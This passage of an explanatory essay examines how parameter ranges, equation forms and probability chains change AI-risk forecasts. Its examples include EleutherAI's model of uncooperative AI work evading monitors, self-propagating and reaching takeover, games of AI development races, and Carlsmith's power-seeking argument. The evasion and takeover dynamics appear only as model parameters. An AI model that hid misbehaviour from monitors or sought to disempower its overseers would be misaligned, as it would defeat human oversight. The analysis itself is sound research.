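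Sobol indices depend on the ranges in the same way. In the four-cell example, d and g were equally important. If developers knew that d was 0.4, the remaining uncertainty would all come from g. If they knew that d was 0.6, there would be no uncertainty about a runaway. An input that the modeller never varies has an index of zero, however strongly it affects the outcome.

Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's warning that modellers may "massage" the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks acceptable. When a model informs policy, they recommend that an analyst check whether anyone has inflated or deflated the input ranges. This is difficult for AI misalignment because there is often no measured range to compare with the chosen one.

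### What brings EleutherAI's model below 10 percent

EleutherAI argues in its popular explainer that a simple model is enough to find out which policies would change the result. In the full post, it looks for them by varying one thing at a time in the central case. Four of these changes bring the long-run uncooperative share below 10 percent.

| Change | Central value | Needed | In the Monte Carlo simulation |
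|---|---|---|---|
| Less leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | below 0.03 | in about 37% of draws |
| Weaker self-propagation | 1 | below 0.7 | never, since the range starts at 0.85 |
| More monitoring | 1 times today's effort | about 3 times | only as a combination of two separate draws |
| Faster repair of documented faults | 1.27 | about 6 times as fast | never, since the fix rate is constant |

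EleutherAI considers the leakage value well within the plausible range. It sees no strong reason to expect such weak self-propagation or a large natural advantage for monitoring. But developers could get the same result as a natural advantage by investing three times as much in monitoring relative to AI development.

Even if developers fixed every documented fault almost immediately, the share would stay near 8 percent, because they can only fix what they have found. The necessary sixfold increase would also raise the central fix rate to 7.6, far above the range of about 1.1 to 2.0 estimated from five Anthropic model cards. If the fix rate instead drops to somewhere between 0.75 and 0.8, the share in the published equations grows towards full takeover.

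The monitoring sweep changes two inputs. Tripling monitoring effort cuts the evasion advantage, a, from 2 to about 0.7, and it also cuts the failure surface that automation creates relative to monitoring. The second effect is essential, because if this passive failure surface stayed the same, the equations would still give a long-run share of more than 17 percent even if uncooperative systems made no effort to evade monitors.

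### What hardly matters, and for which result

Human leakage, humans' skill at monitoring compared with AI, and the uncooperative share at the start make little difference to where the central path ends. EleutherAI found that none of the changes to the human side of the model keeps the path safe, because human labour becomes negligible in the long run.

The turnover rate, γ, affects only how quickly the share approaches its long-run value, so its importance depends on which output the modeller analyses. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) notes that when a model produces a time series, one can calculate Sobol indices for a single number taken from the series, such as its maximum. Turnover would have an index of zero for the long-run share but a nonzero index for the date at which the share crosses 10 percent.

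EleutherAI also varied δ, the fraction of intercepted work that is lost, from 0 to 1 and found no qualitative change in its results and only a weak effect on the numbers. In the published equations, the long-run share is about 20 percent at δ = 0 and more than 35 percent at δ = 1. The central path therefore fails the 10 percent test at any δ, but δ still matters for estimating the long-run share.

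The starting share is the easiest of these inputs to misjudge. It makes no difference in the long run if leakage stays at 0.062, but EleutherAI inferred that leakage rate from a starting share of 5 percent. If the true share today is 2.5 percent, the same calibration gives a leakage rate of about 0.03, and the central path ends close to the 10 percent line instead of at 25 percent. A sweep that varies the starting share while holding leakage fixed misses this effect.

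### What a global analysis would add

Each of the four rescues in the table changes one parameter from the same baseline, so the table doesn't show how smaller changes combine. In the published equations, lowering leakage from 0.062 to 0.045 gives a long-run share of about 15 percent, and lowering self-propagation from 1 to 0.85 gives about 14 percent. Neither change alone brings the share below 10 percent, but the two together bring it just under. Two modest changes can therefore be enough for safety, without the large change in a single parameter that the separate thresholds suggest is necessary.

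Interactions between parameters also reduce safety. Without self-propagation, leakage at its central value would keep the share near 5 percent, so leakage is dangerous mainly because uncooperative work then reproduces itself. The effort developers need also depends on the amount of leakage. EleutherAI set leakage at 0.9 to represent the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a new generation of AI is almost entirely misaligned. Tripling the monitoring is then far from enough, and even with monitoring and repair both 30 times as productive, the share stays slightly above 10 percent.

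The sampled worlds include such combinations because all seven inputs vary together. But EleutherAI reports only how many worlds end safely, not how much each input contributed. With the other inputs at their central values, no self-propagation rate in the sampled range brings the share below 10 percent, so the other inputs must be at least partly responsible for the safe worlds. Leakage is an obvious candidate. First-order and total indices would show whether it dominates or whether most safe worlds need several favourable draws. The usual formulas for these indices assume independent inputs, but EleutherAI rejects implausible draws, which makes today's observed fraction and the long-run one slightly dependent. A useful analysis would also have to vary the fix rate and include lower self-propagation rates, since the present ranges exclude two of the four rescues.

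Tadepalli (2026) uses a related model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* to examine whether AI research could keep accelerating without more computing power or more human researchers. In the model, the acceleration continues only if AI becomes capable of new research tasks fast enough and becomes efficient enough at those it can already do. Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research effort that must exceed 1. The central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency.

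Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 percent of Tadepalli's draws, which is unsurprising because one of the two returns is so close to its threshold. Learning the rate of efficiency progress would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while learning all the other inputs would resolve 24 percent. If these are shares of variance, the remaining 31 percent comes from interactions between efficiency progress and the other inputs. When the draws are ranked by efficiency progress, none in the slowest fifth leads to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85 percent in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli puts more weight on the outcome's sensitivity to efficiency progress than on the 49 percent, because it shows what researchers should measure next. That sensitivity still depends on the sampled ranges, and published estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten.

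### When a parameter can stay unknown

An unidentified parameter is harmless if it does not affect the output. *Global Uncertainty-Sensitivity Analysis on Mechanistic Kinetic Models* (2019) points out that an input has no influence if and only if its total Sobol index is zero. A first-order index of zero is not enough, because the input may still affect the output through interactions with other inputs.

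In the small model, whether the share settles depends only on whether (1 − d) g is below 1. Audits may be unable to determine the leakage, k, but this question can be answered without it. Predicting the level at which the share settles does require k, because doubling k doubles that level.

Sometimes the data determine a combination of parameters but not each one separately, and the output depends only on the combination. In the small model, a full audit history determines (1 − d) g but neither d nor g, so an auditor could be confident that misalignment will stay bounded under present policy without knowing whether it will settle at 5 or 10 percent. Tadepalli's model has the same property. Its level of AI technology has no natural unit, so the data cannot determine how strongly technology affects capability, efficiency or the difficulty of finding new ideas. Multiplying all three effects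 by the same number would fit the data equally well. But the two returns are ratios of these effects, so the multiplier cancels and the conclusion doesn't change.

Of two weakly supported parameters in EleutherAI's model, only one can change whether the outcome exceeds 10 percent. EleutherAI describes δ as the parameter with the weakest empirical support, yet the central path ends above 10 percent for every possible value of δ. Self-propagation has not been measured directly either, but raising it from 0.7 to 1.04 moves the long-run result from just under 10 percent to full takeover.

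## How the choice of equations changes the conclusion

Every sensitivity analysis in the last section, including Sobol indices, changed the numbers in a model but not its equations. Several equations are often plausible for the same relationship, and uncertainty about which one is right is called structural uncertainty. Adding race pressure, r, to the small model creates this uncertainty, because the modeller has to choose a functional form for the effect of r on the detection share, d.

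### Three curves for race pressure

Suppose everyone agrees that d is 0.6 without a race and that a very mild race lowers it by 0.006 for every 0.01 of r. At least three simple curves fit that description:

- linear: d = 0.6 (1 − r)
- exponential: d = 0.6 e^(−r)
- reciprocal: d = 0.6 / (1 + r)

A modeller could defend any of these curves. On the linear curve, each equal increase in pressure removes the same amount of checking, until none remains at r = 1. On the exponential curve, each equal increase removes the same fraction of the checking that remains. The reciprocal curve suits developers who give up some checks easily but resist giving up the rest, and it leaves half of the original detection share at r = 1.

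With k = 0.02 and g = 1.5 as before, the curves give these results:

| | Linear | Exponential | Reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection share at r = 0.1 | 0.540 | 0.543 | 0.545 |
| Observed rate at r = 0.1 | 3.48% | 3.45% | 3.43% |
| Detection share at r = 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Settled share at r = 0.5 | runs away | 44% | 20% |
| Runaway begins at | r = 0.44 | r = 0.59 | r = 0.80 |

At r = 0.1, the detection shares differ by less than 0.006. Even if auditors knew k and g exactly, they would have to check about 400,000 systems before the gap between the linear and the reciprocal curve was twice the sampling error. At r = 0.5, the same two curves disagree about whether misalignment stays bounded at all. (The 44 percent is too high for the small model to be reliable, but it does show how close the exponential curve is to the threshold.)

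The curves separate slowly even in a strong race. If r jumps from 0 to 0.5, the true share after five generations is 17 percent on the linear curve, 13 percent on the exponential and 11 percent on the reciprocal. Audits would report 5.2, 4.8 and 4.5 percent, although growth is runaway only on the linear curve.

Data from a mild race can therefore establish how steeply detection starts to fall, but not how the curve bends later, which determines where runaway begins. A Monte Carlo run that varies the slope but keeps the linear form will not show this uncertainty, because every draw is a straight line.

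Race pressure, r, also has no natural unit, so changing how it is measured can turn one curve into another. For example, the exponential curve becomes a straight line when plotted against r′ = 1 − e^(−r). The choice between the curves is meaningful only if the modeller ties r to an observable quantity, such as the number of rivals or the length of the leader's lead.

Climate economists have had the same argument about damage functions, which their models need to convert a rise in temperature into lost economic output. In 2013, the economist Robert Pindyck wrote that he considered these functions arbitrary. One well-known model used a reciprocal form, and another economist had proposed an exponential form with larger losses at high temperatures. Pindyck pointed out that neither form rested on any theory, and no one had data on economies at such temperatures.

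### Why takeoff speed cancels

A race might also simply make everything happen faster. In EleutherAI's model, this cannot change the outcome, for a reason that lies in the form of the equations. Let A be total AI labour and Λ (capital lambda) a growth factor that measures how fast labour currently turns into more AI. In a month, AI labour grows by ΛAT and uncooperative labour by ΛAU, where T is all new work and U the new uncooperative work that gets through. The uncooperative share, u, then changes by Λ(U − uT) a month. The model's clock, which counts growth in AI labour, advances by ΛT a month. Dividing one by the other gives

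change in u per unit of the clock = U/T − u,

and Λ has disappeared. (The full model also multiplies this by the turnover rate.) A fast and a slow takeoff pass through the same series of shares on different dates. Competition is dangerous in this model only if it changes how developers divide their labour, for example by moving people from monitoring to capability research.

Takeoff speed cancels out only if every flow contains the same factor, so monitoring, evasion and repair must all speed up together. EleutherAI warns that a term tied to calendar time would make the result depend on takeoff speed again, in a way that is easy to miss. The direction of the effect would depend on the term. A faster takeoff would be safer if new failure surface accumulated by the month, because less of it would build up per unit of AI labour, but more dangerous if repair took a fixed number of months.

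There is some reason to worry about repair. EleutherAI's fix rate, ρ, comes from a calendar measurement, the roughly four months in which known misbehaviour halved. If people need those four months however fast AI labour grows, ρ falls as growth speeds up. The published equations, with the other central values unchanged, then give:

| Doubling time of AI labour | Fix rate, ρ | Long-run uncooperative share |
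|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.78 | about 19% |
| 5 months | 1.27 | about 25% |
| 3 months | 0.76 | full takeover |

All three doubling times are within EleutherAI's range. Whether speed matters therefore depends on whether AI systems will take over enough of the repair work for it to keep pace with everything else.

EleutherAI relaxes the assumption of a common growth factor when it examines how the developers in the scenario *AI 2027* recover control. In EleutherAI's model, recovery takes about 30 times as much monitoring and repair. In the scenario, developers slow AI progress about tenfold and, on a rough reading, spend ten times as much on safety. If the effect of safety spending grows with its square root, this gives 10 × √10, or about 32. But the slowdown contributes its factor of 10 only if safety work continues at its old pace while AI growth slows, so a pause that stopped both would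 contribute nothing.

### Constant, jumping and volatile rates

Leakage is constant in EleutherAI's model, but in the *AI 2027* scenario it jumps when the developers train a system called Agent-4 and falls again once they become careful. EleutherAI thinks real leakage would vary more than in its model but less than in the scenario.

One argument for a gradually rising rate is that more capable systems will pursue broader goals, which conflict with more of the constraints that developers want them to respect. A system told to do well on a set of benchmarks has little reason to break the law, but one told to increase its company's market share may have some. EleutherAI answers that its estimates come partly from tests with conflicting incentives, and that a constant rate is a reasonable default. It also argues that counting all of today's misbehaviour as self-propagating already accounts for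 some of the rise.

How leakage changes over time affects whether anyone would notice a takeover. EleutherAI compares two scenarios that both start with today's observed rate of about 2.5 percent and end in near-total takeover by the time AI labour is 100 times human labour. In one, leakage is 0.47 throughout, the true share is already near 40 percent, and monitors observe only about 7 percent of misbehaviour. In the other, leakage jumps to 0.9 after AI labour has reached ten times human labour.

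After the jump, the observed rate rises and then falls, because uncooperative systems have to work for a while before they can develop new ways to hide. If monitors observed 10 percent of misbehaviour and the true share rose suddenly from 25 to 80 percent, audits would at first report a rise from 2.5 to 8 percent. The smooth path produces no such rise and fall. EleutherAI chose the smooth path as an illustration and does not consider its very low observed fraction plausible today. Still, an alarm tested only on simulated jumps could miss a gradual change.

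Rates that fluctuate are a further possibility, and as the last section described, they leave fewer of the sampled worlds below 10 percent.

Average self-propagation can also rise because some kinds of uncooperative work propagate more strongly than others. Suppose half of it propagates at 0.7 and half at 1.3, so the average is 1, EleutherAI's central value. After one round of copying, the stronger half makes up 65 percent of the total and the average is 1.09. In the published equations, a constant rate of 1.04 is enough for full takeover. This example leaves out new leakage, which could keep adding weak kinds. Strong kinds may also produce weak ones, as in the earlier example of the corrupted training dataset. EleutherAI suggests splitting each pool into about five classes to represent these differences, but does not expect the change to clearly raise or lower the predicted risk. It would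 also add many parameters that nobody has measured.

### Letting alignment come first

Equations can also set the order of events. In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying the probabilities of several premises, a calculation that doesn't specify when events happen. A modeller with a background in health economics later rebuilt it as a race between three outcomes, where the first to occur rules out the others: an AI catastrophe outside human control, a solution to alignment, and a catastrophe with some other cause.

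The dates came from a 2022 survey of people concerned with AI risk. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how the question was asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. In a model that uses only the medians, alignment therefore always arrives a few years after the catastrophe. But about a fifth of the respondents expected alignment first. When the modeller drew dates from all the answers and kept the other probabilities at their averages, the risk of an uncontrolled AI catastrophe fell from 9.8 to 6.7 percent.

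As an invented example, suppose a catastrophe is due in 2045, 2055 or 2065 and alignment is solved in 2050, 2060 or 2070, with all nine pairs of dates equally likely. The median date for the catastrophe is five years before the median date for the solution. But the solution comes first in three of the nine pairs, so it prevents the catastrophe a third of the time.

In the same example, the benefit depends on how the model pairs the dates as well as on letting them vary. If rapid progress in AI brings both dates forward, 2045 is paired with 2050, 2055 with 2060 and 2065 with 2070. The solution is then always too late, and the benefit disappears.

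The model may also count the chance of solving alignment twice. Respondents who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent may already have allowed for someone solving alignment in time, and the race then subtracts that possibility again. The modeller tried to avoid this by distinguishing alignment that turns out to be trivially easy from alignment that takes work, but respondents may not have made that distinction.

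The modeller also cautioned that the survey had ambiguous questions, that alignment may come in steps instead of all at once, and that money or expertise may limit it more than time does. A more detailed model can be wrong about details that a product of probabilities leaves open. Some of the missing AI risk had also moved to other disasters, such as nuclear war. Still, the test shows that a choice hardly anyone had discussed could change the estimate by about a third.

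### What rivals know about each other

The small model represents race pressure as a single number. Game theorists instead try to derive how much safety competitors give up, based on what those competitors want and know. In *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

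Consider two teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own. If one of them cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se to it, so the gain is εse/μ. But half the time it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds risk, at a cost of ε/2. The two balance at

s = μ/(2e),

or at full safety if this is above 1. With μ = 1, both teams stay completely safe until enmity reaches 0.5, after which safety falls, reaching 0.5 at the maximum enmity of 1. This is a fourth shape for the race curve, flat at first. Anyone who had observed only mild races of this kind would conclude that competition doesn't affect safety.

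The paper's formulas give the following risks of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity, e | Range of capability, μ | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row, the outcome is safest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Revealing a rival's capability helps in some cases but not in others. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, so the winner takes large risks only if both teams are weak. When teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close behind.

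Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of this game but dropped the assumption that the highest score always wins. If the two scores are x and y, the first state wins with probability

e^(mx) / (e^(mx) + e^(my)),

where e is now the base of natural logarithms, not enmity, and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time at m = 1, 65 percent at m = 6 and 99 percent at m = 50. As m goes to infinity, the game becomes the one in *Racing to the precipice*.

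This change affects whether public information is safer than private information. When luck matters a lot, cutting safety gains little even for a state that knows it is evenly matched with its rival, so public information mostly helps by showing unequal rivals that they need not compete. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public information is safer than private information below m = 6 and riskier above it. The difference at high m can be small. At these values, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which describe infinite m, give a risk of 49.5 percent either way. With μ = 2, they give 38 percent for public information and 30 percent for private.

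In both papers, learning their own capability does not make states safer. The papers differ on whether revealing a rival's capability is dangerous because they use different rules for converting a lead into a win. Advice on whether governments should disclose their progress in AI therefore depends on decisiveness (m), which Emery-Xu and colleagues admit is difficult to quantify. They propose using scientists' confidence as a clue. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, which suggests low decisiveness. The researchers also match the model to four historical cases, including the space race and South Africa's secret nuclear programme, but they chose these cases as illustrations, so the match is weak evidence.

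The result also depends on whose safety affects the risk of disaster. In an extension, Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety matter as well as the winner's. If both count equally and enmity is 0.9, states that know nothing about capabilities choose only 55 percent as much safety as they do when only the winner's matters, unless they were already choosing the maximum. Each state benefits less from its own precautions because its risk now depends partly on its rival's.

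*Safety Not Guaranteed* presents a related model in which the laggard's behaviour depends on enmity between the rivals. If they are only moderately adversarial, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

*To regulate or not* (2019) includes no hidden capabilities, so it cannot show how information affects the race. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) restates and extends its game. Two developers race through many rounds for a prize. An unsafe developer moves s times as fast as a safe one (here s is speed, not safety), but loses everything with probability p. Developers tend to copy strategies with high payoffs.

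In a short race, the prize outweighs all other earnings. Two safe developers get half of it each. Two unsafe ones also get half each, s times as quickly, but lose it with probability p, so both would do better by being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s. However, safety spreads by copying only if it pays better against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p to be above 1 − 1/(3s). With s = 1.5, developers would be better off if all were safe whenever p is above 33 percent, but they choose safety only when p is above 78 percent, so regulation could help between those values.

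In a very long race, earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and the advice reverses. Cimpeanu and colleagues describe a low-risk region where developers are too cautious and regulators should encourage faster work. Less regulation is also needed if a few developers have far more connections than the rest, but arranging developers on a regular grid changes almost nothing.

The 33 percent threshold also depends on who bears the harm. In *To regulate or not*, a disaster harms only unsafe developers, so at s = 1.5 the pair counts as better off being unsafe even when the chance of disaster is 30 percent. If a disaster also harmed the public, as in the other two games, safe development would be better for society even at a much lower risk of disaster.

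### A curve that reaches infinity

The best-known dispute over the choice of equation in AI forecasting concerns the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project built to estimate when AI would automate coding. One of its methods extrapolates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the "superexponential" version, each doubling of the horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, the second takes 4.5, and the horizon becomes infinite after 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 months because infinitely many doublings fit into that time.

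Such a curve makes the starting point matter much less. Suppose coding is automated at a horizon of 1,024 hours, and the first doubling takes five months:

| Horizon today | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10 percent shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50 months | 33 months |
| 1 minute | 80 months | 41 months |
| 1 second | 109 months | 45 months |

Reducing today's horizon by a factor of 3,600 delays automation by almost five years if the doubling time is constant, but by only one year on the superexponential curve. The computational physicist titotal made this a central objection in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). In that critique, titotal found that the curve reached infinity at nearly the same date almost regardless of the inputs, and saw no good justification for its shape.

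One argument for some acceleration is that a system that can manage a one-year project may need few new skills for a two-year project, while going from an hour to two hours may require many. But this supports any curve that bends upwards, not the 10 percent rule in particular. A short record would not single out that rule either, since the first four doublings take about 17 months with it and 20 months without it.

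The AI Futures Project replied that the model was imperfect, partly for lack of time, but still the least bad one available, and that publishing it let others see the reasoning and improve on it. The critic thought nobody should base decisions on a model unless it had strong conceptual support or fit existing data well. Other readers took positions in between. *The practical value of flawed models* accepts the criticism of the curve but defends using imperfect models. Its writer had already set the curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the critique but argues that in several places it demands too close a match with past data.

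Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project had released an updated model on 8 June 2025, eleven days before the critique appeared. The update addressed some of the objections, but titotal thought most of them still applied. In December 2025, the group published a successor that forecast the full automation of coding about three years later than the earlier model had. The group attributed most of the delay to a lower estimate of how much partly automated research speeds up AI progress, so the largest revision did not come from the disputed curve.

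## The comparison with the Drake equation

The simplest equation for combining uncertain quantities is a product, and the best-known product of guesses comes from astronomy. The Drake equation, named after the astronomer Frank Drake, estimates N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy that we could detect:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L.

R is the number of stars that form each year, f_p the fraction of them with planets, and n_e the number of habitable planets around each such star. Life arises on a fraction f_l of those planets, and intelligence develops on a fraction f_i of the planets with life. A fraction f_c of intelligent civilisations can be detected, and they remain detectable for L years.

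Suppose ten stars form each year, half of them have planets, each of those has one habitable planet, the next three fractions are all 0.1, and civilisations last 10,000 years. Then N = 10 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 50. If each of the three fractions is 0.01 instead, N is 0.05.

Critics say the Drake equation just multiplies guesses to produce another guess. The historian of astronomy Steven Dick complained that its results differ by a factor of 100 million and that scientists fill it with their own prejudices. This is much like the charge that a simulation only restates its assumptions. The astronomer Jill Tarter defended the equation as "a wonderful way to organize our ignorance". In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) quote both Dick and Tarter and argue that the real mistake is to use a single number for each factor.

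### Why an empty galaxy need not be surprising

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle that our galaxy has so many stars but shows no sign of other civilisations. Sandberg and colleagues illustrate their solution with a toy example. Nine factors, multiplied together, give the probability that a star has a civilisation, and each factor is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 0.2. Setting all nine to the middle value, 0.1, gives a probability of one in a billion per star. With 100 billion stars, the expected number of civilisations is then 100, and the probability of an empty galaxy is about 3.7 × 10^(−44). When Sandberg and colleagues drew the nine factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty 21 percent of the time.

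The expected number is 100 in both calculations, because the average of a product of independent factors equals the product of their averages. But the random draws vary widely, with huge numbers of civilisations in some and none in others. Similarly, if a galaxy is equally likely to have 200 civilisations or none, the expected number is 100 even though the galaxy is empty half the time.

For the real equation, the researchers first measured uncertainty by the disagreement among published estimates. They drew a published value for each factor at random, multiplied the values, and repeated this many times. N averaged 53 million but was below 1 in 30 percent of the draws. They treat an N below 1 as meaning that we are alone in the galaxy. They then used ranges based on their own reading of the science, and N averaged 27 million, with a median of 0.32, and was below 1 in 52 percent of the draws.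 Most of this uncertainty comes from the rate at which life arises on a habitable planet, which has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude in their calculation. Even when every other factor had its most optimistic published value, N was below 1 in 41 percent of the draws.

The failure to find anyone raises the 52 percent to between 53 and 99.6 percent, depending on the evidence used. Sandberg and colleagues stress that their prior figures describe the state of knowledge and are not a new measurement of the galaxy.

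### A chain of premises about AI

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) similarly multiplied the probabilities of six premises, each assuming the earlier ones are true, to estimate the risk of catastrophe by 2070. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or military strategy, make plans, and understand how to gain power over people. His estimate was about 5 percent, which he had raised to over 10 percent by May 2022.

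Carlsmith called these numbers unstable. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1 to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also regarded the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. He mainly hoped that the premises would make disagreements more productive, which is also how Tarter defends the Drake equation.

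*'Dissolving' AI Risk* treated this chain like the Drake equation. The health economist who wrote it later rebuilt the chain as a race between catastrophe and a solution. The essay was entered in a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that estimated the risk at 15 percent if someone builds such AI. Of the 42 people who answered the essay's survey, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. The survey asked about AI that escapes human control, so it included a step to exclude catastrophes that someone deliberately orders.

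| Step | Carlsmith | Survey average |
|---|---|---|
| Building such AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | taken as given |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 97% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 73% |
| Nobody deliberately orders a catastrophe | not a separate step | 63% |
| Deployed systems meet situations in which they can do great damage (for Carlsmith, they also seek power there) | 65% | 85% |
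| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 57% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 87% |
| Product | 5% | 19% |

The economist made each synthetic forecast by drawing one respondent's answer to each question at random and multiplying the answers. In about half of the 5,000 forecasts, the risk was below 3 percent, a level that the Future Fund had said would change its plans. In about 5 percent of them, the risk was 50 percent or more. The geometric mean of the forecasts (the 5,000th root of their product) was 1.6 percent, which became the essay's headline figure. The essay puts the simple mean at "perhaps around 15%".

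The 1.6 percent is the wrong number for most decisions. The Fermi paradox concerns the probability that N is zero, which can't be read from an average N of 27 million. In the AI chain, each draw is already a probability of catastrophe, and the overall probability is the mean of the draws. Replacing single values with independent distributions leaves this mean unchanged, just as it left the expected 100 civilisations unchanged. The mean of the synthetic forecasts should therefore be close to 19 percent, the product of the survey averages, and the essay's own rough figure of 15 percent is close to that. The essay concedes that one could dispute whether 1.6 percent represents fair betting odds.

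The geometric mean is also very sensitive to tiny values. If nine forecasters put the risk at 10 percent and the tenth puts it at one in a million, the simple mean is 9 percent and the geometric mean is 3.2 percent. If the tenth forecaster says one in a trillion instead, the simple mean is still 9 percent, but the geometric mean falls to 0.8 percent.

### Six uncertain factors

A smaller example shows what the different averages measure. Suppose a catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, and each has a probability of either 0.1 or 0.9, with both values equally likely. If the six probabilities vary independently, there are 64 equally likely combinations.

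| Factors at 0.9 | Number of combinations | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 53% |
| 5 | 6 | 5.9% |
| 4 | 15 | 0.66% |
| 3 | 20 | 0.07% |
| 2 or fewer | 22 | below 0.01% |

The mean is 0.5 to the sixth power, or 1.6 percent, which matches the essay's headline figure by coincidence. The median is 0.07 percent.

The mean is the probability of catastrophe for someone who doesn't know which combination is true. Sixty-four worlds, one for each combination, would have one catastrophe on average. An insurer who set premiums by the median would collect less than 5 percent of the expected claims.

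The median describes what someone would probably find if they could learn the six true values. They would have about a two-thirds chance of finding that the risk is 0.07 percent or less, and a 1 in 64 chance that it is 53 percent. This helps in deciding whether to investigate before acting, and the essay recommends spending much more to find out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. It singles out whether people could contain a misaligned AI, a question that also accounts for most of the difference between its experts and the other respondents. But someone who has to act before learning those values faces a risk of 1.6 percent.

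Now suppose that all six factors have a common cause, so that either all are 0.1 or all are 0.9. Each factor still averages 0.5, but the mean product rises from 1.6 percent, its value if the factors are independent, to (0.9^6 + 0.1^6)/2, or 27 percent. This is the probability of catastrophe for someone who believes that the six dangers occur together. The geometric mean is 0.07 percent in both cases, so it doesn't reflect a correlation that makes catastrophe 17 times as likely.

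Drawing each answer from a different respondent removes any correlation between one person's answers. The economist calls the method "incredibly brittle" to correlated parameters. The survey results weakly suggest such a correlation, because people asked directly for the overall risk gave an average of 23 percent, above the 19 percent from multiplying the average answers. We would expect a gap in this direction if pessimists about one step are usually pessimists about the others. But respondents may also have been thinking of routes to catastrophe that the six steps leave out.

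### Do long chains make the risk look too small?

Critics call the typical error in such chains of probabilities the multiple-stage fallacy. The standard example, from Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 he listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. He gave Trump at most a 50 percent chance at each stage, which made the overall chance about 2 percent. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 75 percent.

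The six-factor example can explain most of this gap. If the stages are independent, passing four doesn't change the chance of passing the last two, which is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 percent. If all six depend on one hidden strength, four successes make it almost certain that every factor is 0.9, and the chance of passing the last two is 81 percent.

According to Arbital, people who estimate an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of successive stages make three mistakes. They don't change their minds enough when they imagine that the earlier stages have happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so adding stages can make almost anything look unlikely. The entry grants that a low initial estimate for Trump may have been reasonable, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who named the fallacy, considers the whole approach a "doomed methodology".

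Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) makes this objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, arguing that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) lists three requirements for surviving artificial general intelligence (AGI): a way to deploy it that prevents global destruction, a solution to technical alignment, and organisations that can manage the deployment safely. Someone who assigns 50 percent to every uncertain claim would put the risk at 12.5 percent if catastrophe needs three failures, but at 87.5 percent if survival needs three successes.

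Carlsmith replies that some outcomes do require several unlikely events, such as winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack. He had also tried a three-premise version, which still gave about 5 percent, and he doubts that the argument can be much shorter. He objects to the reversed chain because survival may not require every item on the list. For example, a research community that isn't very competent might still solve the alignment problem if it is easy.

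The same dispute arose over a blogger's five-stage estimate of 2.6 percent. The blogger defended it by saying that each stage was conditional on the ones before and that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply. Max Harms, another MIRI researcher, answered that calling a probability conditional doesn't ensure that one has imagined the condition properly. He also gave an example in which the bias runs the other way. If someone splits survival over a century into single years and gives each year a cautious 99 percent, the chance of extinction comes to 63 percent.

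Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, but the result can mislead if some steps are not necessary or if the probabilities are not adjusted enough for the earlier steps being true. Even then, a chain can help locate a disagreement. On Carlsmith's three-premise version, Soares's estimate is 77 percent, about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their views on whether the technology will arrive by 2070 account for a factor of 1.3, and their views on the difficulty of alignment account for 2.7. The largest factor, 4.75, comes from their views on whether misaligned systems, once deployed, would disempower humanity.

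### What carries over to accumulation simulations

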